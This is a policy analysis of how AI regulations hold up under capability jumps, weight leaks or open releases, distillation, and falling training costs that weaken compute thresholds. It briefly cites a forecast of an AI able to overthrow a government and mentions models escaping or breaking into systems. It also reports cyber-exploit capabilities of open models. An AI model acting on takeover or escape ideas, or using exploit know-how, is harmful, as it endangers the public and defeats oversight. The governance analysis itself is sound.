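Past jumps may be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Better systems could find more efficient ways to use existing computing power, which would produce still better systems that could find further improvements. If each round brings enough progress to sustain the next, capability could rise very quickly without any new data centres.

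The argument depends on how long that loop would continue before the improvements ran out. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, described the extreme case as roughly ten years of progress in six months. Erdil considers the evidence too weak for high confidence and gives such an event a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of such an event above 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are close to automating the whole research process and are slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027.

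Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that on the current path there is a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree on a different point with the people who expect an explosion. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they point out that most evaluations of how well AI can do AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their own first experiments with open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced.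 They plan to repeat the experiments as models improve.

The fast scenario implies very large shocks for a stress test. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace, so each month brings 20 months of progress, 19 more than the trend. If a regulator took 30 days to examine a model, the developer's newest system would be about 20 months of normal progress ahead of it by the time the report was finished.

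Such a shock is still worth testing despite Erdil's scepticism. A 10 to 20 percent chance is close to Tarullo's estimate for the adverse scenario in the 2009 bank tests, which supervisors thought likely enough to prepare for. But if Erdil's later dates are right, legislators will probably see smaller jumps first and have time to repair their rules, which is a good reason to start by fixing failures under mild shocks.

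The view of Kapoor and colleagues affects how much time a tester should allow between the arrival of a capability and its effects more than it affects the size of the jump. If a harm requires thousands of companies to change how they work, the tester can allow months or years. A small group with access to the model can carry out a cyberattack without any such change, so the tester should allow very little time. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and therefore want society to become better at withstanding harm. A rule that fails to delay a model may still help if it warns the people who have to defend against that model.

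### Three sizes of jump

No formula determines how severe the shocks should be, but a mild, a serious and an extreme jump are enough to compare most rules. The table sets these at six months, 18 months and four years of normal progress, and converts them into points on the imaginary index, which gains 1.25 points a month. It also shows how long each jump would take at a steady 20 times the normal pace.

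| Size of jump | Points above trend | Time at 20 times the normal pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 7.5 | About 10 days |
| 18 months | 22.5 | About 4 weeks |
| 4 years | 60 | About 11 weeks |

A six-month jump is slightly smaller than Epoch AI's central estimate for Mythos Preview. It also equals the hidden lead of a laboratory that releases a model twice a year. A jump of this size has probably happened already, so a rule that would fail after one needs fixing now, whatever one believes about future jumps.

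The 18-month jump exceeds the 13-month upper end of Epoch AI's interval, but only modest bad luck would be needed to produce a gap that large. If a jump equal to 13 months of progress followed six months without a release, a regulator would be 19 months behind. Its staff would still recognise the kind of model in front of them, but many of their tests would be too easy for it, and any list of dangerous abilities might be out of date.

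None of the AI cases above comes close to a four-year jump, but it is included because automated AI research might produce one, a possibility that informed people take seriously even when they doubt it. For a jump this large, the tester should assume that the regulator's staff cannot assess the model with their existing methods. The tester can then check which powers still work without an assessment, such as an order to stop using the model until someone can examine it.

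Officials may find "18 months of progress" hard to picture, so the tester can compare a model from 18 months ago with today's best and list the tasks that only the newer one can do. The scenario then assumes that another jump of that size happens overnight. For the four-year jump in December 2026, the older model would be the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of November 2022.

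The four-year test is not enough on its own. Most rules will probably fail it, so a legislature couldn't learn from the results which rule is weakest or which one a small amendment would save. An opponent of regulation could also use the results to argue that no rule is worth having. And a rule that passes the four-year test may still fail a test with a smaller jump. Suppose a law lets a minister halt any model that poses an "unprecedented" danger. A four-year jump would clearly qualify, so the minister could act within hours, but officials might spend weeks arguing about whether a six-month jump did.

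## Modelling a leak or a sudden open release

A regulator still knows which company has the model after a capability jump, but may not know who has it after a leak or an open release. A tester therefore has to ask who holds the model, who knows about it and what anyone can still undo. The answers differ between four events. A thief can copy the weights and keep them secret, someone can leak them publicly, or the developer can release them deliberately and lawfully. In the fourth, distillation, a competitor trains its own model on the original model's outputs without obtaining the weights.

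| Event | Who holds it | Who knows | What people can still reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret theft | The developer and one thief | Perhaps only the thief | Nearly everything, if police recover the only copy |
| Public leak | Anyone who downloads the files | Everyone, within days | Links on cooperative platforms, and use by law-abiding firms |
| Deliberate release | Anyone who downloads the files | Everyone, on a date the developer chooses | Everything before the release, very little after it |
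| Distillation | The developer, plus a competitor with a similar but separate model | The competitor, and the developer if it notices the traffic | The competitor's access, but not what its model has learned |

A spy or criminal who secretly steals a model has a reason not to share it, since it is worth less to them once everyone has it. The number of possible attackers stays small, but the regulator may not hear of the theft for months. If a rule gives companies three days to report a theft, the three days begin only when the company notices, so the tester has to assume some delay between the theft and its discovery.

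A public leak and a lawful release put the same files into circulation but affect defenders differently. The owner of leaked weights keeps its legal rights, so a bank's security team may be afraid to use them, while criminals will use them anyway. After a lawful release, the security team can use the model too. A developer can also prepare for a planned release. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, while vetted security partners evaluated it for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai chose that period itself. *Beyond the Binary* found large differences in safety practices between developers and no commonly adopted standards.

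Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains, but a competitor can use the same technique to acquire abilities faster and more cheaply than it could develop them itself. Unlike somebody who only downloads a file, the competitor has to train a model, so a rule triggered by training might apply.

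### Why a release is nearly irreversible

The developer of a closed model can ban users, monitor use, patch a failed safeguard or withdraw the model. The developer permanently loses all four controls once users can run the weights on their own computers, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

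The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a patched version, but anyone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old one. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse this training, and safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of two Chinese models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from a large group of technology companies that support openness, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

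Some reversal is possible, because platforms can delete copies and businesses can switch to other models, but it may be slow. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their November report compared it with the spread of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace. A downloaded model can be harder to find than a radio on a tower, because developers can adapt and rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

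Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor guide to how widely American firms use these models. If a regulator ordered every user of a dangerous open-weight model to stop, it would have no list of users to notify, even of the companies willing to obey.

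The chairs worry mainly about dependence on China, and they want American developers to offer competitive open-weight models. They did not conclude that open weights are a mistake.

### What still limits the harm

Running a large downloaded model takes hardware that few people own but many can rent. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. If each weight takes up half a byte, the model fills 1.4 terabytes, as much memory as 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. AISI estimated that a long attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models in the comparison. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a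 year.

Skill is a stronger limit, at least for now. AISI's simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even though the network had no active defenders. GLM-5.3 is better. Epoch AI used it to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. The open-model researcher Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to get a victim to visit a prepared website, and that this is only one step in a longer operation.

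People without hardware usually use a hosting company, which can monitor customers and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. This stops careless misuse better than determined misuse, because a determined attacker can look for a less watchful host. A rule that applies only to developers will miss these hosting companies, which still have some control after a release.

Defenders can use the model too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital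 can.

### The record since 2023

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023, offering the weights to approved researchers. Someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and Stanford researchers had trained that version to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Meta asked platforms to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and in July it released the next version openly. No catastrophe followed, but this is weak evidence about the effects of a leak today, because LLaMA was far less capable at hacking than current models.

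Leaks of frontier weights have been rare since then, but open releases have not. Mistral released Large 4 in late October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The useful measurement for a stress test is the lag between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 64 days earlier, while Ergo was 175 days behind. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed. A tester should use the figure from release day, since that is when the ability becomes available to everyone.

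Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for general capability between January and May 2026. Its latest figure for cyber skills is from October, when Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

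The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, intentionally or not, so the longer lag may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

An average lead can also hide a shorter lead in one dangerous ability. The House chairs cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.3, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. They conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. The developer competes with Zhipu, but Lambert, who favours open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 reached that level.

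Distillation may help explain how the followers keep up. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused a longer list of laboratories (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026) and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). Also in September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese firms and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

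Anthropic and the US government both have reasons to emphasise copying, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability a model gained from them. But if distillation accounts for much of the followers' progress, the lag depends partly on who can use the newest closed models. Offering a model only to vetted customers may lengthen the lag, because a public launch gives copiers access to the exchanges they need. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) says that one distillation case had already involved the company's most capable class of models.

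### Turning the lag into three severities

The lag between the best closed models and open ones gives defenders time to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has the same ability. For a test about cyberattacks, six months is a reasonable figure for the usual lag, close to Epoch AI's latest figure and within AISI's range. Halving it gives three months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has already come closer than that on general ability. Zero lag means that the newest model becomes open because somebody leaks it or its developer publishes it.

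Suppose that a developer launches a closed model with a new hacking ability at month 0. The government takes one month to arrange access for the people who maintain important software. The maintainers then need four months to find the worst flaws, write fixes and get users to install them. Installation is included because a published fix can help attackers until users have it, as the Firefox experiment showed. The regulation passes if the maintainers finish before the ability becomes openly available.

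| Severity | Ability becomes open | Defenders' head start | Defenders finish | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual lag | Month 6 | 5 months | Month 5 | None |
| Half the lag | Month 3 | 2 months | Month 5 | 2 months |
| Zero lag, lawful release | Month 0 | None | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Zero lag, public leak | Month 0 | None | Month 5 | 5 months |

Defenders can download the model and start work at once after a lawful release, but after a leak they wait a month for authorised access while attackers use the stolen copy.

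The programme passes only if the lag is at least five months, which is its breakpoint. AISI's range for the cyber lag starts at four months, so the programme could fail without any leak or unusual release. If the defenders had access on launch day, the breakpoint would fall to four months.

The table doesn't cover every case. If someone secretly steals a model on launch day, only that attacker gains the ability, but they have it for the whole five months while everyone else believes the programme is on schedule. If someone leaks a model before its developer launches it, defenders lose their head start, and the regulator may never have seen a test result for the model.

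### The dispute over open weights

The July open letter argues that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. It also argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure that can break in ways outsiders can't detect. Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic had not signed when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) covered the letter. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from free models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so commercial interest gives no reason to trust one side over the other.

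The more careful case for openness judges a release by its added risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, hired experts, closed models and earlier open ones. Lambert applied this reasoning to the hardest example, arguing in the autumn that even an accidental open release of Mythos Preview in April would have led to more cyber incidents but would not have fundamentally changed the risk.

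A weakness of this argument is that every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each make the same attack 7 percent more likely, each increase looks small, but together they almost double the risk. Anyone who relies on added risk should therefore compare the whole series with a baseline from a fixed date.

Security researchers who oppose releasing dangerous abilities stress that nobody can undo a release. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders. AI might help develop a vaccine after someone released a deadly pathogen, but many people would die before it was ready. Some of the letter's signatories also see limits to what should be released openly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned in August about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills.

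The biological case differs from the cyber case because people can't install a fix overnight. If the defenders in the example above needed 24 months instead of four, they would be exposed for 19 months even at the usual lag. But the present danger may be small. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 and judged its contribution to catastrophic risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it found low risk with substantial uncertainty. The model it reviewed was closed, and AISI cautions that its findings about the cyber lag don't carry over to other abilities.

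Lambert treats the warnings about cyberattacks as a testable prediction, and in early autumn was confident that events would prove it wrong. A wave of critical software flaws in October made Lambert "nervous" about that view. By the end of the month Lambert still largely held it, but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, and distinguished technology companies working much harder from public infrastructure failing. The House chairs offer more direct evidence. An attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. However, one series of breaches can't show whether the attacker would have failed without the tool.

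Better incident records would help settle the matter. Investigators would need to report which model an attacker used, whether a closed model would have refused the same requests, and whether older tools would have been enough. If serious attacks rose well above trend in the months after a release such as GLM-5.3, and most of the extra attacks depended on that model, the case for restriction would be much stronger. If attackers mostly used closed models or older tools, the added-risk argument would be stronger.

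Incident records leave out attacks that defenders prevented, so researchers should also compare how quickly organisations fix flaws with and without an open model, especially organisations that lack access to the best closed models. For biology, researchers should gather evidence before any incident happens. They can run controlled trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with an open model, a closed model with safeguards, or only the internet. If the open-model group did clearly better, that would support the biologists' warnings. A series of trials showing no clear advantage would weaken those warnings, but only for the models tested.

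## Testing compute thresholds when costs fall

After a large fall in the cost of training, the authority may not know who has trained a model, which it would at least know after a leak. It might first hear of a newcomer's model from the victims of an attack.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers needed a measure they could apply before anyone had seen what a model can do. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but many proposed alternatives, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adds that training compute correlates with capability and risk.

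Compute also tracks spending. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Anthropic's chief executive put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. Transformer, an AI news publication, argues that hardly any company would spend hundreds of millions on a model and then lie to the government about it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has independent technical means to check the compute developers report or find runs they don't disclose, so the authority relies on the expense of large runs to make them hard to hide. Falling costs also weaken this protection, since a company can conceal a $2 million project more easily than a $200 million one.

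All of this is useful only if capability keeps tracking training compute. It did so fairly reliably when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. The link still exists. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best accuracy developers had achieved at each level of pretraining compute, and found that it rises smoothly with compute and then levels off. Models with similar compute still differ widely, so compute is a better guide to what a developer could achieve than to what a particular model can do.

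GPT-5 is the clearest exception. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on further training of a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept increasing pretraining at its earlier pace.

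A legal threshold fixed at, say, 10²⁵ FLOP also works as intended only if that much compute produces about as much capability in 2028 as it did in 2024. Better training methods change the relationship between compute and capability every year, and a cost collapse would change it suddenly.

### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose the pass mark is that the authority learns of every model with a named dangerous ability before anyone outside the developer can use it. Call the training compute that this ability needs today C, the threshold T, and the yearly efficiency gain g. If g is 3, developers need a third as much compute each year for the same ability. They need C ÷ g after one year, C ÷ g² after two, and C ÷ gᵗ after t years. The threshold stops working when that amount has fallen to T, which happens when gᵗ = C ÷ T. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the time until then:

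t = ln(C/T) ÷ ln(g)

Let C be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 3, and let T be the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. C is 50 times T, and the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.91. The threshold lasts about 3.6 years at g = 3 (3.91 ÷ 1.10) and about 1.7 years at g = 10 (3.91 ÷ 2.30). A single 50-fold gain would eliminate this margin immediately.

A smaller shock uses up part of the margin, and ordinary progress then uses up the rest. The sixfold gain in the table is roughly two years of progress at one doubling every nine months. The other gains test how much more the threshold can withstand.

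| Sudden efficiency gain | Compute then needed | Time left at g = 3 | Time left at g = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 6-fold | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 years | 11 months |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10 months | 5 months |
| 50-fold | 10²⁵ | None | None |

A tester who checked only the day of a 20-fold gain would record a pass, because a newcomer would still have to cross the threshold. But the legislature would have less than a year to lower it. The time a threshold lasts grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the compute the dangerous ability needs and the threshold. If the ability initially needed ten times as much compute, the threshold would last 2.1 years longer at g = 3 and one year longer at g = 10.

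### Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain

The figure of three comes from research on older models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The data ended in 2023 and left out the later phases of training that have since become important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, which also comes from a 2024 study.

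More recent estimates are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all phases of training together, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. In the formula, that range gives 5.6 years down to one year. The uncertainty is large because developers often don't publish their training compute, and models soon score close to the maximum on any benchmark, so it can't show a long trend. The statistical methods are also fragile. One of the earlier papers behind the estimate assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that progress might be up to nine times slower than the paper found.

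The rate that matters for a threshold is how quickly followers can match an ability that another developer has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured this by tracking the least compute that any developer had used to reach a given score. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. The paper gives a more cautious estimate of 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. At g = 20, the threshold in the example lasts 1.3 years.

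A critic commenting on the forum version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, objected that the results for different scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The critic also thought that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with extra compute for each answer. Yet the critic's own forecast for one score implied a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year, so the critic disputed the method more than the likely answer.

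Followers may catch up quickly partly because they can train on the outputs of a stronger model. That stronger model has to exist first, and its training probably crossed the compute threshold, giving the authority some warning.

g may also differ between developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, and their experiments suggest that much of the rest appears only in large training runs. A newcomer with a small cluster may therefore benefit much less from better methods than the published averages imply. But a developer just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP isn't small, so this does little to reduce concern about that threshold.

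### Why price figures don't belong in the formula

Epoch AI also estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That number measures what users pay to run a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or competitors cut their profit margins. Neither of these reduces the operations needed for training, so the number is not a suitable value for g, where it would give 1.5 years.

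The price of using a model can fall while its training compute rises. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, so that it matches a larger one and costs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the cost of each answer roughly tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. Users would then pay less for a model that was closer to the compute threshold, or over it.

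Estimates of how fast costs fall also vary widely by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports price declines of 9- to 900-fold a year across benchmarks and levels of performance. For open-weight models on one set of difficult science questions, better algorithms accounted for a decline of about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

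The same distinction shows that a threshold counted in operations still works when chips get cheaper, but fails when training needs fewer operations, whatever they cost. Chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. If chip prices suddenly fell 50-fold, a newcomer would still need 5 × 10²⁶ operations to build the dangerous model, and would have to report. Cheap chips cause a different problem, because far more developers can then afford to cross the threshold.

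### When a threshold covers too many models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They projected the total compute available for AI, with a median growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

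The researchers then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90 percent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and they assumed that the proportions would stay similar. They also varied the largest run's share, mostly between 5 and 50 percent. They repeatedly drew imaginary models from these distributions to get a range of possible model counts.

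| Threshold | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

These counts are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. Some developers may offer their models only in China, for example, while a company that modifies somebody else's model could add to the total. The database also leaves out many less prominent models.

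A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI's latest actual count, which runs only to about mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be above it. Many of the compute figures for individual models are rough. When developers disclosed too little about training, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models with known compute.

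An authority staffed to examine 30 models could be overwhelmed by 165, many of which would be ordinary by 2028. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold would avoid this. If the rule covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

But a relative threshold rises as the largest run grows, while the compute needed for any particular ability falls by a factor of g a year. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI*. If that continues, the ratio of the compute needed (C) to the threshold (T) shrinks by a factor of 5g a year, so the threshold lasts t = ln(C/T) ÷ ln(5g) years. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the dangerous ability needs all of it, and the threshold starts at a tenth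 of that. At g = 3, the relative threshold lasts 10 months, compared with 2.1 years for a fixed threshold that starts at the same level.

A compute threshold should rise with the frontier if its purpose is to examine the newest and most capable models, but it has to fall as training becomes more efficient if its purpose is to find everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability. Legislators therefore have to decide which purpose a threshold serves, because a single threshold can't serve both for long.

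### What training compute leaves out

Using more computing power on each answer can make up for a smaller training run. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite a technique that let a Qwen model with about four billion weights perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ when it can make many attempts or reason for longer. That hundredfold reduction would be twice what is needed to evade the threshold in the worked example. But the user has to pay for the extra computing every time, so this route suits a few valuable attacks better than thousands of cheap ones.

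Tools and scaffolds add further gains. A scaffold is the software around a model that breaks up its tasks, stores its notes and lets it operate other programs. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Developers may not discover the best scaffold for their model before they release it, and once somebody publishes a good design, anyone can copy it. The person who builds the scaffold hasn't trained a model, so they have no duty under a rule about training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the EU's provisions on general-purpose AI apply to models and not to the systems that people build from them.

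When a developer builds on an existing model, it can be unclear whose compute counts. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and adds 3 × 10²⁴ of its own. The total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but neither developer exceeded it alone. Distillation raises a similar problem because rules typically count the compute used to train the smaller model but not the larger one it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute.

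Even within one company, a rule may leave out some of the compute used to develop a model. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from text that another model had written, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as all of phi-4's pretraining. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, did not count such compute, although the EU does. Epoch AI and its co-authors found that existing rules also leave out the compute developers spend on reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning so that it learns from the better ones. If a rule left out half of the compute behind a dangerous model, the threshold in the worked example would last about eight months less at g = 3.

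Even a complete count of operations could mislead, because some add much more capability than others. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a difficult mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent in 8,000 steps, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o. The score on PhD-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as the original pretraining. Using that compute for more pretraining would have changed the score very little.

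Goemans and colleagues accept that the quality of the underlying model may remain the main limit on what people can do with it, and they recommend rules for systems, companies and cloud services in addition to rules about models. Their argument is strongest against a regulator that checks a model's training compute and examines the model only once.

### DeepSeek as a test case

The nearest thing so far to a real cost shock came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It released two open-weight models: V3 on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many investors concluded that advanced AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion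 in market value.

The $5.6 million was only part of the cost of creating V3. According to DeepSeek's report, the figure excluded earlier research and experiments with the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excluded staff salaries and the cost of buying a cluster of chips, and R1 needed further training. A competitor without DeepSeek's experience would have had to spend much more to repeat the achievement.

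These omissions hardly matter for a compute threshold, though, because the law counts training operations, not research budgets. A forum estimate in *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts the pretraining of an updated R1 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Adding a fifth for reinforcement learning, as with R1-Zero, would raise the total to only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

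Whether V3 was ahead of the trend depends on which model it is compared with. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 was at least as capable 21 months later and used a seventh of that, so the compute needed fell about threefold a year, which is not ahead of the trend. DeepSeek also presented V3 as comparable to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released only seven months earlier and which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That comparison implies a fall of about 60-fold a year, or about 17-fold if the estimate for GPT-4o is too high by Epoch AI's typical error.

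According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it is less mysterious that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months if software improves several-fold each year, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation. That may well be right, but DeepSeek's R1 was near the frontier, and its training compute alone would still not have triggered the EU's extra duties if they had applied in January 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that the Commission can also use other criteria to classify models, but calls compute the most concrete one.

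DeepSeek has continued to build capable models with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that training V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below the EU's threshold. But demand for chips has kept growing, though some investors expected it to collapse. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of training frontier models 3.5-fold. Leading developers used better methods to build more capable models rather than to save money. So a threshold can still apply to frontier companies while missing followers only months behind.

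### The case for keeping thresholds

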